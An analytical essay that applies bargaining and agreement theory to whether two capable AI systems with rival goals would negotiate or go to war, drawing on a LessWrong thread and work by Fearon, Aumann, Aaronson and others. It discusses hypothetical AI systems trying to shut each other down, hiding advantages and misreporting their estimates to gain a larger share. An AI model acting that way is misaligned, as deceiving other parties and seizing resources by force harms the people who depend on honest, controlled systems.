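# Bargaining, private information and war between AI systems

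## Why should rational agents ever fight, if fighting wastes resources?

In the theory of bargaining, a war is a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as territory or computing power. Either could try to take it by force, but both would lose something in the fight. War in this sense is any fight that settles a dispute by force and destroys some of what both sides value, so it includes tanks crossing a border and one computer system trying to shut down another. Political scientists use the theory to explain why states fight. Some writers on artificial intelligence use it to ask what would happen between two very capable AI systems that have different goals and can harm each other.

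There is a short argument that rational agents would make a deal instead of fighting. The two sides could agree beforehand to whatever outcome a war would produce, and keep everything the war would have destroyed. Some people consider this close to a proof that sufficiently rational systems never fight. Others think it ignores the main difficulty, which is that each side knows things the other doesn't.

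### The claim that capable agents would skip the war

Both views appear in the comments on a post from 26 June 2017 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that an AI deciding whether to cooperate with another AI faces much the same problem as an AI deciding whether to rewrite itself, because in both cases it has to rely on an agent too complex for it to understand fully. A commenter objected that the cases differ, because an agent that builds its own successor knows what goals it put in, while an agent that meets a stranger has to rely on what the stranger tells it, and even source code offered as proof could be fake. The commenter concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, unless perhaps they are copies of the same program, because destroying the other agent is safer than trusting it. The commenter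 also admitted to having once put this conclusion too strongly.

The reply was flat disbelief. War wastes resources. If two agents fight because they disagree about who would win, then at least one of them has a false belief that is hurting it, and sufficiently rational agents would not let that happen. They would agree on how the war would probably go and share out the resources in that proportion. Later in the thread the claim gets its fuller form, with an answer to the worry about hidden advantages. Set out in steps, including two that the thread mostly takes for granted (3 and 6), it goes like this:

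1. War destroys resources. Any result that two agents could reach by fighting, they could also reach by agreement, with more left over.
2. An agent with a hidden advantage has a reason to reveal it, because the other agent can promise it a larger share on condition that the advantage turns out to be real.
3. The two agents can check whether it is real, and they can do so without ruining the advantage and for less than the war would cost them.
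4. Once everything is in the open, they agree on all questions of fact and differ only in their values.
5. How a war between them would go is a question of fact, so they agree on that as well.
6. Both can bind themselves to the division that follows from the forecast.
7. They therefore skip the war and divide the larger total according to its predicted result.

The claim depends heavily on what "sufficiently rational" means. The thread's defence of it uses a demanding standard, closer to a mathematical ideal than to anything human, that includes the ability to make commitments, meaning promises or threats that the agent cannot later break. This makes step 6 part of the definition. One commenter said it is unclear whether a superintelligence would have this ability. At one point the defence also rules out any idea of rationality that leads agents into predictable waste. That is reasonable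 as an account of ideal rationality, but if any pair of agents that ends up fighting counts as irrational because they fought, the claim cannot be false, and nobody can use it to predict what two actual systems would do. To be worth testing, the claim has to be that very capable agents would be able to do what steps 2 to 6 require.

The critics in the thread mostly attacked the steps about hidden information. An agent that merely mentions a secret advantage gives the other side useful information. To show that the conditional promise in step 2 is binding, the agent making it may have to open its source code to inspection, which would reveal its own secrets. Taken to its conclusion, this process ends with both agents disclosing everything to a neutral arbiter, which would need control of all the relevant resources to prevent cheating. The agents would then have more or less merged into one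 before bargaining started. The commenter who made this argument expected that, realistically, there would be many cases where one side thinks its hidden information makes it better off fighting than bargaining.

The fallback defence was that two agents on the brink of war could agree on a less wasteful procedure that predicts its outcome, such as a simulated war or a real one confined to one per cent of the universe, and commit in advance to accept the result. Another commenter had a hunch that if agents know so little about each other that they would rather fight than bargain, they may also know so little that they would rather fight than promise to exchange information and then bargain. Moving the agreement one stage earlier does not obviously help, since the agents would still have to reach it without that information.

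Nobody in the thread settled this. The commenter with the hunch proposed solving small games with hidden information to see whether war is ever a rational choice. The other side doubted that this would achieve much. But political scientists had by then been studying such games for more than twenty years, and the commenter was drawing on the article that underlies much of that work.

### Fearon's puzzle

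Wars are costly, and yet they keep happening. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, sorts the attempts to make sense of this into three groups. Perhaps leaders are irrational. Perhaps the leaders who order a war enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or perhaps leaders who weigh all the costs and risks may still end up fighting. His article is about the last possibility alone, and he treats each state as a single rational actor. (That simplification may matter for AI as well. A commenter under *Self-modification as a game theory problem* pointed out that a superintelligence need not be one unified agent either, and that the part of it that chooses war might be able to push the costs onto another part.)

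On Fearon's account, war needs explaining because, however it ends, both sides would have done better to reach the same outcome without fighting. This is true even when the costs are small or the winner gains far more than it spends. The only exception is a side that enjoys fighting for its own sake. Both sides also know before they start that fighting will be costly. An explanation therefore has to identify what stopped them from finding, in advance, a settlement that both preferred, and showing that war looked attractive to someone is not enough.

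Several familiar explanations fail this test. One is anarchy, meaning that no world government exists to stop states from using force. Fearon accepts that this matters, but it doesn't explain why a state would use force when doing so wastes resources whatever the outcome. Another is preventive war, where a declining power attacks a rising one before it is too late. The rising state has an obvious motive to prevent the attack by making concessions while it is still weak, so this explanation is incomplete unless it also shows why the rising state can't do that. The most natural explanation is that states go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose, but some arithmetic shows what is wrong with it.

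### The bargaining range

Fearon uses a simple model of two states in a dispute to show that, under very broad conditions, there are bargains that both would prefer to a fight. The standard way to set up such a model is to treat war as a lottery with an expensive ticket. Let everything at stake be worth 1 in total. If agents A and B fight, A wins all of it with probability $p$, and B wins all of it with probability $1-p$. Whoever wins, A loses $c_A$ by fighting and B loses $c_B$. These are their costs of war. What each side expects from fighting, its war payoff, is its chance of winning times the stakes, less its cost of war:

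- for A, $p - c_A$
- for B, $1 - p - c_B$

Suppose a peaceful division gives A a share $x$ and B the remaining $1-x$. A prefers this to war if $x > p - c_A$, and B prefers it if $1-x > 1-p-c_B$, or equivalently $x < p + c_B$. Both therefore prefer any division with $x$ between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$ to fighting. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width $c_A + c_B$, the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so it is never empty if fighting has any cost.

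Suppose two AI systems, A and B, could fight over 100 units of resources. Each has an even chance of winning them all, and fighting would use up 20 units of each side's resources. Each side's expected payoff from war is therefore 50 minus 20, or 30 units, and neither should accept less than that in a negotiation. But both do better than war under any split that gives A more than 30 and less than 70 units and B the rest. An even split gives each side 50, which is 20 more than it expects from fighting.

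Making one side much stronger does not change this. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the costs stay the same, A's war payoff rises to 60 and B's falls to zero. The range of settlements both sides prefer to war now runs from 60 to 100 for A, which is exactly as wide as before. A settlement at 80, the expected result of the war, leaves each side 20 better off than fighting would. B loses whatever A gains from better odds, so the two war payoffs always add up to the full stakes minus both costs, while a peaceful deal divides the full stakes. People tend to call a war like this simply rational for A because its expected benefits exceed its costs, but that cannot be the whole explanation of why it was fought. This reasoning is also, in effect, the proof of step 1 in the LessWrong argument, and it is a good proof.

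However, the existence of a range does not determine where in it the two sides will settle. In the even-odds example, there are 40 units between the worst deal A would accept and the worst deal B would accept, and every unit one side gets leaves one less for the other. Those 40 units are also the total gain from avoiding war, so anything the two sides spend on negotiating and checking each other's claims reduces that gain.

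The algebra depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is a single true probability of winning and both sides use it. If A and B use different values of $p$, A's value sets the bottom of the range and B's sets the top, so the bottom may not be below the top.

Another assumption is that neither side loves risk. Suppose each side liked gambling so much that it valued an even chance of 100 units as highly as a sure 95. After subtracting its cost of fighting, 20, it would want at least 75 to stay at peace. Two such agents would want 150 units between them and there are only 100, so they would fight. Dislike of risk instead widens the range of deals both sides would accept. An agent that would swap the even chance for a sure 40 would settle for 20. The assumption therefore rules out only a taste for gambles, which seems a modest requirement for a rational agent, although rationality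 doesn't strictly forbid such a taste.

The third assumption is that the sides can divide the stakes finely enough for some division to fall inside the bargaining range. One LessWrong commenter joked that the argument fails if the resource is the head of one of the agents on a plate. Another commenter defined war as an attempt to turn the other agent off, and on that definition the stakes do look indivisible, since an agent is either running or not. Fearon grants that indivisible stakes could in principle make war rational, and gives the examples of abortion in domestic politics and which prince sits on the throne of Spain. He finds this explanation less convincing than the others because disputes usually have many parts, so one side can compensate the other with something else. The sides can also take turns or draw lots.

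Agents whose survival is at stake could draw lots instead of fighting. If a war would give each an even chance of being shut down, a coin toss would give them the same chance without destroying anything else, so in principle both should prefer it. But the loser would still be running and armed after the toss, and would have every reason to break the agreement. Even though survival can't be divided, the obstacle to a peaceful settlement is therefore the difficulty of ensuring that the loser keeps its promise.

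### Private information and common knowledge

Fearon thinks two explanations for war hold for rational states. One is the commitment problem, where two sides may be unable to reach a deal they both prefer to war because at least one would have an incentive to break it later. This threatens step 6. The other is private information and the incentive to misrepresent it, which threatens the earlier steps.

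Private information is anything relevant to the fight or the deal that one side knows and the other does not. Suppose B cannot tell which of the two cases above it is in. A might be an ordinary agent with even odds, or a strong one with an 80 per cent chance of winning. In game theory terms, A has two possible types. The bargaining range runs from 30 to 70 with the ordinary type and from 60 to 100 with the strong type. Peaceful deals still exist. If B gives A 65, for example, neither type will fight. But if A is ordinary, B has given up more than twice what it needed to. B could instead offer 40, which the ordinary type would accept, but the strong type would fight. Asking A which type it is does not help much, because an ordinary A also does better if B believes it is strong.

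Fearon accepts that rational leaders may misjudge each other's strength or willingness to fight. Unlike the usual accounts of war by miscalculation, he asks why they cannot correct these mistakes by talking, and he answers that each side can gain by misleading the other.

The hidden fact can also be how much a side cares about what is in dispute. The costs $c_A$ and $c_B$ measure a side's losses relative to what is at stake for it, so they depend on how much it cares. Suppose A and B dispute a data centre, and each would lose the same ten servers in a fight. If the data centre is vital to A's goals but much less important to B, those servers might be worth only 5 per cent of the stakes to A and 40 per cent to B. At even odds, A would fight rather than accept less than 45 per cent of the value of the data centre, while B would settle for a little over 10 per cent. B can know how many servers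 A would lose without knowing how much A cares. This is awkward for step 4, where the agents agree on all the facts and differ "only" in their values. An agent's values are themselves facts that the other side needs to know in order to bargain, and they are probably among the hardest to check from outside.

Agreement on the facts is also not quite enough to prevent a fight, because the facts may not be common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. An announcement to a full room creates common knowledge, but sending everyone the same message in private letters does not, because no reader can be sure what the others have read.

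Two agents can agree about the odds of winning and still fight if one of them does not know that they agree. Suppose that A and B are disputing 100 units and that war would cost each of them 20. A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 95 per cent, so its expected payoff from war is 75. B's spies have found out about the weapon, and B would now hand over all 100 units rather than fight. A does not know this. It thinks B still believes the odds are even, in which case B would concede at most 70. A therefore sees no deal worth proposing. It does not want to reveal the weapon by explaining its advantage, so it attacks.

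The LessWrong argument therefore works only if the two agents agree about how the war would go and each knows that the other agrees. The usual reason for expecting this of rational agents is Robert Aumann's theorem about when they must hold the same beliefs. But the theorem has its own conditions, as a commenter under *Self-modification as a game theory problem* objected.

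## Would rational agents come to agree on every question of fact?

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people start from the same prior, and it is common knowledge between them what probability each now gives to some event, then those two probabilities must be equal. An agent's prior is the probability it gives to each possible state of the world before it learns anything private, and its posterior is the probability it arrives at afterwards. The people in the theorem are Bayesians, which means they move from prior to posterior by ruling out the states that their information excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. They need not have seen the same evidence, or even know what kind of evidence the other has. If the event is "A wins the war", two rivals who met these conditions would agree on $p$, the probability that the bargaining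 range depends on.

*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015), a talk for high-school students, explains the short proof in plain terms. Each agent's information sorts the possible states into groups. The agent can tell which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is the true one. To construct a set $S$, we start with the states that A considers possible. We then add every state that B would consider possible if any of those were true, then every state that A would consider possible in any of those, and so on until $S$ stops growing. The two agents have common knowledge that the true state is in $S$, but of nothing more specific.

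Now suppose it is common knowledge that A's probability for the event is $q$. Then A's probability must be $q$ in every one of its groups inside $S$, because otherwise somebody along the chain would have to allow for a different value. These groups together make up exactly $S$, so the probability of the event across $S$ is also $q$. The same reasoning applies to B. Since the agents share a prior, the event has only one probability across $S$, so A's and B's probabilities must be equal.

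Common knowledge is a stronger condition here than it looks. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and A would win a war in states 1 and 4. A can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and B can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. The true state is 1. A knows only that it is 1 or 2, so A puts its own chance of winning at 1/2. B knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so B puts A's chance at 1/3.

Each of them can already work out the other's estimate, because B's estimate is 1/3 in both of the states that A considers possible and A's estimate is 1/2 in every state. They still disagree, and neither has made a mistake. But they lack the next level of knowledge. B does not know that A knows B's estimate, because B cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 A would not know whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

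### Agreeing by taking turns

Talking can supply the missing levels. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) restate a theorem they first published in 1982. Two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates, without giving reasons. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced something else. If the number of states is finite, the exchange always ends in agreement. In the example, it goes as follows.

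| Announcement | States in which the speaker would announce this | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/2 | all four | nothing |
| B: 1/3 | 1, 2 and 3 (in state 4 B would announce 1) | state 4 |
| A: 1/2 | 1 and 2 (in state 3 A would now announce 0) | state 3 |
| B: 1/2 | 1 and 2 | nothing more |

In the third line, A repeats its estimate of 1/2, and this changes B's estimate. A had already excluded state 4, so B's announcement did not change A's estimate. In state 3, however, A would have known only that the state was 3 or 4, and on learning that it was not 4, A would have realised that it was going to lose. When A repeats 1/2, B can therefore exclude state 3. That leaves states 1 and 2, so B moves to 1/2.

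The process has to stop because every informative announcement splits at least one group of states into smaller ones. Bayesians don't forget, so the groups never rejoin, and a finite number of states allows only a finite number of splits.

The exchange of estimates need not look like progress, though. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two rational agents can stick to different estimates for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Their 2023 paper shows that almost any finite sequence of estimates, however erratic, could be the opening of a conversation between two perfectly rational agents, except that when either announces complete certainty, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, both agents announce 1/4 twice and then jump to 3/4. Somebody watching two AI systems repeat incompatible forecasts to each other could not tell from the transcript whether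 they were stuck or one round away from agreement.

Agreement also doesn't mean that the agents have pooled what they know. Suppose A has one of two kinds of weapon and B has one of two kinds of shield, with all four combinations equally likely, and A wins only if the kinds match. Each knows only its own equipment. Both announce a probability of 1/2 that A wins, as they would have with any combination, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, even though the two facts together would settle who wins. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition, called rectangle substitutes, under which agents who reach agreement also end up accurate. Roughly, each agent's information must add less when more of the other's is already available. In the weapon and shield example the opposite holds, since either fact is useless without the other.

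Step 4 of the LessWrong argument, in which the agents agree on all questions of fact, goes further than the theorem supports. A and B agree about the war but still disagree about A's weapon, since A knows the truth about it and B puts it at even odds. This may not matter much for avoiding war, because the $p$ that both sides use does not have to be right. They could split the stakes evenly and never find out who would have won. If they discussed their equipment honestly, they would find out, and the side that would lose would have been better off with the even split.

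### Must rational agents have the same prior?

Without a common prior, agents can share all their relevant information and still disagree. Suppose A and B both know that the state is 1 or 2, and that A would win a war in state 1 and lose it in state 2. A's prior gives state 1 a probability of 3/4 and B's gives it 1/2, so they disagree about A's chance of winning. Since they have the same relevant information, no further announcement will change either estimate, and the disagreement can itself be common knowledge.

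The standard argument that this can't happen to rational agents goes back to John Harsanyi, the economist who in the late 1960s worked out how to analyse games with private information. Two rational agents with exactly the same information would have no grounds for assigning different probabilities. Any difference between their probabilities must therefore come from a difference in what they have learned, so before learning anything they would have assigned the same probabilities.

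Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* presents an argument for common priors. Suppose two people have different priors. Something must have caused the difference, perhaps their friends or their kindergarten teachers. Before that influence, they had the same prior, so their apparent priors are really posteriors reached from the same starting point. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson trace this back to conception, where only genes can make the difference. But for all you know, your prior was swapped with another person's at birth. How much confidence should you have in an opinion if you know that with different genes you would hold the opposite one?

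Aaronson takes this argument seriously but rejects the common prior. He finds nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience that predicts or requires one. Sunday school to some extent sets five-year-olds' prior, since they do not arrive with a probability for every possible religion and then update on what the teacher tells them. This seems right, and it exposes a gap in the regress, which assumes that every cause of a belief is evidence the believer has taken into account. The gap is even clearer for AI systems. If a designer gives one system a starting probability of 50 per cent for some event and another 75 per cent, there was no earlier time when the two agreed and then learned different things.

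Another question is what would determine the common prior. Aaronson argues that human genes can't, because a prior has to cover every possible experience, including those of a five-legged extraterrestrial, and by the same reasoning the extraterrestrial ought to share it. Mathematics might determine it instead. One proposal gives more probability to sequences of experience that a short computer program could generate, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. When several events are about equally complex, the choice of language affects their probabilities more than the events themselves do.

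Hanson also argues that an agent should have a prior about which prior it would end up with, and that from this standpoint it has no reason to favour its own. Aaronson replies that an agent can work out what it would believe under someone else's prior without wanting to believe it. He doubts that there is exactly one rational prior, but he doesn't conclude that all priors are equally rational.

Even if Harsanyi's side is right about what ideal rationality demands, that would not help much with the claim about war, because that claim concerns very capable systems. Capability makes an agent better at updating from its prior, but doesn't obviously give it the same prior as its rival. A defender of the claim might redescribe the difference in priors as a difference in values, an idea that belongs with proposals for merging the two agents.

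### How long would agreement take?

Even with a common prior, the conversation might last absurdly long. Aaronson initially suspected that this was the real reason why honest people disagree, and then proved that it mostly isn't. He relaxed the goal from exact agreement to agreement within some margin $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For this, the two agents never need more than

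$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To agree within 10 percentage points nine times out of ten, for example, they need at most 1,000. The surprising part is that the amount they know does not appear in the formula. They might each have a page of private evidence or a data centre full of it. Nor does the bound hide the cost in the length of the messages, since it grows only by a constant factor if each message is a two-bit summary ("high", "medium" or "low").

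The proof tracks the square of each agent's estimate, averaged over all the states. As long as the agents disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, each message raises the larger of these two averages by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. But the estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average of their squares cannot exceed 1, and such disagreement can last for at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

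Two rivals on the brink of war can tolerate a large disagreement about who would win. In the earlier example, where war costs each side 20 of the 100 units at stake, a deal exists as long as A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by less than 40 percentage points. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 62 messages, so the length of the conversation would be a poor explanation for a war between honest agents with a common prior.

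However, the probability of success in this guarantee is calculated from the agents' own prior, so it means only that both expect to agree when they start the conversation. If the true state is one that they both considered very unlikely, the conversation could take much longer. Aaronson conjectured that guaranteeing approximate agreement in every state could, in some cases, require a number of bits proportional to everything the agents know.

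Computation is a more serious obstacle. If it takes $n$ bits to describe the state of the world, a perfect Bayesian needs a prior over $2^n$ states, which is infeasible when $n$ is 10,000. Aaronson therefore asked whether agents with limited computing power could imitate the conversation. He assumed that they can work out the quantity in dispute for any given state and draw random samples from the states that either agent considers possible. He also had them add a little random noise to their announcements, so that a tiny error in an estimate would not turn one message into a completely different one. Such agents can hold a conversation that even a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians.

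The computation required does not grow with $n$, but it grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. Even with the loose margins in the war example, that exponent is around 240,000, up to a constant factor. Aaronson concedes that the procedure is impractical but expected others to improve on it. To count as "sufficiently rational", agents would need either an enormous amount of computing power or a better method.

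### Recent attempts to weaken the conditions

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives a better method for agents who meet repeatedly. In the paper's example, a doctor and a machine learning model discuss a new case every day, exchange predictions until the predictions are close enough, and then see what happened. Neither needs a prior, but each needs a track record of calibrated predictions. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days when the forecast is 70 per cent. Each party's predictions must remain calibrated even when counting only the days when the other party had just made some particular prediction. Ordinary algorithms can achieve this efficiently, and perfect Bayesians with a correct prior achieve it automatically.

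If both parties meet this condition over a long enough series of days, then on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the days they agree within $\varepsilon$ after at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds. This is the same bound as Aaronson's, but it requires neither the common prior nor the impossible computation. On the days they agree, their shared prediction is also more accurate than the one either started with. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) points out that such results do not show that the parties have combined their information.

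This is a real advance, but it is poorly suited to war because the parties need a long series of similar cases and must see how each one turned out. Two AI systems deciding whether to fight might face that decision only once, and a good record on other questions does not guarantee a good forecast on this one. For a single conversation, Collina and colleagues again assume a common prior.

In another version of their protocol, the parties exchange only the actions they would recommend. About $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds are enough if they are allowed to miss the best payoff by a small fixed amount. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines a similar exchange but measures success as a proportion of the payoff. By that measure, reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many bits, even in games that need very little communication to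 solve.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, tries to do without the common prior in a single conversation. The paper is about whether AI systems and people can come to agree on what a task requires, but the mathematics covers any two agents. Its main theorem puts the number of messages needed at the order of

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states. The extra term $D$ is the price of giving up the common prior, and it is a high one. Thirty yes-or-no facts already make more than a billion states. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi finds a further slowdown that is exponential in the number of states.

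Even this may be too optimistic. In the proof, the agents talk until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, and then continue with Aaronson's process. The proof relies on the idea that as long as two agents disagree, one of them can still learn something from some message. That is true of agents with a common prior, but it does not seem to be true of the pair who both know that the state is 1 or 2 and put A's chance at 3/4 and 1/2, because neither has anything left to tell the other. The bound seems to hold only if the agents' combined information would identify the true state, in which case their priors no longer matter.

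### Interpreting the other side's announcements

Agreement by taking turns also requires the listener to know what the speaker would have announced in other states. In the example, B drops state 3 because A would have announced 0 there. To reason like this, B has to know what A can observe, which is a lot to know about a rival. Aaronson addresses this by describing each state in enough detail to include the contents of both agents' minds, so that uncertainty about A's sensors becomes part of the uncertainty about the state. He admits that an agent that stores $n$ bits would then seem to need more than $n$ bits to reason about everything it might be storing. He doesn't solve this problem, but doubts that it is fatal, because only a small part of what an agent knows is likely to bear on the topic.

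B also has to be confident that A took in the previous announcement and drew the right conclusion from it. If B suspects that A wasn't paying attention, A's second 1/2 is no longer good evidence against state 3. This kind of doubt is common among experts. A question on the forum GreaterWrong, *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?*, describes an imaginary community whose members share all their goals but have specialised so far that they can no longer follow each other's reasoning. A decision theorist claims to know something about the future of AI, and the machine learning researchers don't believe it. Each side may be tempted to impose its own view despite their shared goals.

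In theory, the specialists should be able to agree without following each other's arguments. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), Cowen and Hanson point out that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. A Bayesian who trusted the decision theorist's competence would update on the opinion alone, without understanding the argument for it, but the specialists keep disagreeing because they lack that trust.

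In an example from Aaronson, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90 per cent. Most people in Alice's position would expect Bob to move to 10 or 15 per cent out of politeness. But if the two are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect his next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, and she should not be able to predict whether it will be above or below her own. Aaronson observes that hardly any disagreement in history has looked like this. At least one of the conditions for agreement must therefore fail almost all the time among humans, but this doesn't show which one, or whether it would also fail for AI systems.

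Honesty is the condition most obviously in doubt between rivals. Suppose the true state in the four-state example is 3, so that A would lose. After B announces 1/3, an honest A would announce 0. If A repeats 1/2 instead, B wrongly concludes that the state is 1 or 2 and raises its estimate of A's chance from 1/3 to 1/2, which helps A if they are about to divide the stakes. But B can anticipate this, and if it expects A to announce 1/2 whatever the truth, it will learn nothing from the announcement and stay at 1/3. Then in state 1, where 1/2 is A's honest estimate, the two never agree, even though they have a common prior and reason perfectly.

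This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, which applies to estimates that are already common knowledge. A's estimate isn't, because A's announcements have stopped revealing it. The theorem therefore gives only conditional support to the claim that capable agents would avoid war. Two agents will come to agree on how a war would go if they have a common prior, can rely on each other's reasoning and report honestly, but the theorem doesn't show that rivals have a reason to be honest.

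## Can war start because each side expects to win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin when two sides disagree about their relative strength. Neither side will accept less in a negotiation than it thinks it could get by fighting, so if both are optimistic enough about their chances, no settlement satisfies them both. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), count this among the most widely accepted explanations of war. The LessWrong argument is meant to rule out this kind of war, since agents that agree on how a war would go lack this reason to fight.

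Suppose again that 100 units are at stake and that war costs each side 20. If both sides are certain of winning, each expects 80 from war and demands at least 80 to stay at peace. Their demands total at least 160 units, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. This is an extreme case of mutual optimism, which means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 per cent. Mutual optimism doesn't require both sides to think they are the favourite, since estimates of 80 and 30 per cent add up to 110.

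A little optimism isn't enough to close the bargaining range, though. With these costs, as noted earlier, the two sides can be almost 40 percentage points apart about A's chance of winning and still have a deal. In general, with $p_A$ and $p_B$ as each side's estimate of its own chance, and costs measured as a share of the stakes, there is no deal that both prefer to war only if

$$p_A + p_B \ge 1 + c_A + c_B.$$

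The more destructive the war, the more deluded or badly informed the two sides have to be for Blainey's explanation to work.

### Why an opponent's willingness to fight is bad news

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), argue that this explanation fails for rational agents, because each should learn something from the other's willingness to fight. They introduce the idea with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. They then announce at the same time whether they want to play. If both do, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

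Someone who rolls a 4 and thinks no further will want to play, since a 4 beats three numbers and loses to only two. So will someone who rolls a 5 or a 6, while anyone with a lower number declines. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or higher, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should decline. Bob can reason the same way, which leaves only 5s and 6s in the game. Now a 5 can at best tie, so players with a 5 decline too. Two players with 6s are certain to tie and would pay the fee for nothing, so they also decline, and nobody ever plays.

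A good roll corresponds to an encouraging private report about one's own forces. Fey and Ramsay's theorem extends the reasoning to any dispute that meets these conditions:

- The two sides have a common prior and are perfect Bayesians.
- War happens only if both stand firm, and either can choose a settlement instead.
- The terms of the settlement may depend on the true state of the world, including each side's secrets, but not on what either side did to get there.
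- War wastes more than settling does.
- When a war is about to happen, this is common knowledge.

Under these conditions, no equilibrium involves war. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

The proof resembles the one for Aumann's theorem that estimates must be equal if they are common knowledge. Let $W$ be the set of states in which the two sides would fight. In every state in $W$, A expects at least as much from war as from the settlement, because otherwise it would settle. Since A always knows when a war is about to happen, $W$ is made up of whole groups of states that A can't tell apart. Averaging over these groups shows that, across $W$, war gives A at least as much as its share of the settlement. The same is true for B. But this is impossible, because the two shares add up to the full stakes and the two war payoffs add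 up to the full stakes minus both costs. So $W$ must be empty.

Neither side has to announce its estimate for this to work. Fey and Ramsay argue that if two countries both know they are about to fight and can still call each other on a hotline, at least one will want to call with an offer that the other will accept.

They also found that the result requires surprisingly little rationality. Even if both leaders recognise evidence of a coming victory but overlook equally good evidence of a coming defeat, they still won't fight from mutual optimism. The theorem holds as long as neither side ever rules out the true state of the world and each side's mistakes are "nested", meaning that any two sets of states it might consider possible either don't overlap or fit one inside the other.

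The result fails when agents make odder mistakes. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, war is possible in three states, with relative probabilities of 2, 3 and 2, and A wins only in the middle one. A recognises the middle state when it occurs, so in the other two it should conclude that it will lose. Instead, it thinks the state could be either the middle one or the true one, and puts its chance of winning at 3/5. B can't tell the three states apart and puts its own chance at 4/7. If the alternative to war is an even split of 100 units and war costs each side 5, A expects at least 55 from war and B about 52, so they fight.

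Different priors can also prevent a deal. Fey and Ramsay prove that every dispute between rational agents with different priors is equivalent to one between agents who share a prior but process information badly, and vice versa. If A and B are dividing 100 units and have the same information, they might still put A's chance of winning a war at 3/4 and 1/2 respectively. If each would lose 10 units by fighting, A would demand at least 65 and B at least 40, so they couldn't reach a deal. Fey and Ramsay prefer to describe such cases as errors, because assuming different priors doesn't explain why they differ. If two AI systems had different designers, that would easily explain the difference.

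### Can one side impose peace?

The condition that either side can choose a settlement has drawn the most serious criticism. Slantchev and Tarar object that it lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. Suppose A and B are in dispute over 100 units. They have even odds of winning a war that would cost each side 25 units, so each expects 25 from fighting. The settlement gives A 80 and B 20, and both know all of this. B would do better to fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because A's choice to settle is enough to prevent war. Nothing in this example is uncertain, so the peace can't be due to what the agents infer from each other's behaviour.

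The hotline has the same problem. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a side that is content with the status quo can answer every refusal with another offer. It never concedes anything, because its opponent can't attack while the talks go on. They call this result "substantively silly", which seems right.

Fey and Ramsay defend their model by saying they never meant it to be a realistic picture of a crisis. They wanted a setting in which mutual optimism would be the only possible cause of war, and they found that war did not occur there. This is a fair way to test an explanation, but we can learn little from it about agents that can attack unilaterally.

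War returns once a side can refuse an offer and fight. In the earlier case, B couldn't tell an ordinary A, with even odds, from a strong one, with an 80 per cent chance of winning. Suppose war again costs each side 20 and B can make only one offer. Offering 60, which is enough for a strong A, guarantees peace and leaves B with 40. Offering 30 leaves B with 70 if A is ordinary, but leads to a war worth nothing to B if A is strong. If B thinks A is strong with probability $q$, it does better to gamble on the low offer when

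$$70(1-q) > 40,$$

that is, when $q$ is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. Slantchev and Tarar say that B is optimistic when $q$ is below this threshold and that A is optimistic when it is strong. On these definitions, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic, and they conclude that Blainey was right after all.

This isn't quite the war that Blainey described, however. Suppose $q$ is 40 per cent and A is strong. B puts its own chance of winning at 38 per cent and A puts its own at 80, so their estimates add up to more than 100 per cent. But B expects only 18 from war and A expects 60, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 60 and 82. B still makes the low offer because the gamble is worth 42 on average and the safe offer only 40. This war starts because B can't tell which type it is facing and expects to do worse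 by treating every opponent as strong.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) object that Slantchev and Tarar make their conclusion true by definition by setting the threshold for B's optimism at exactly the point where war becomes possible. They also question whether A is optimistic at all, since A knows the true odds. Both objections seem right. Fey and Ramsay also argue that the result fails if B has a tiny amount of private information too, because an ordinary A then sometimes fights as well. This argument is less damaging than it sounds, since these extra wars become vanishingly rare as B's private information shrinks.

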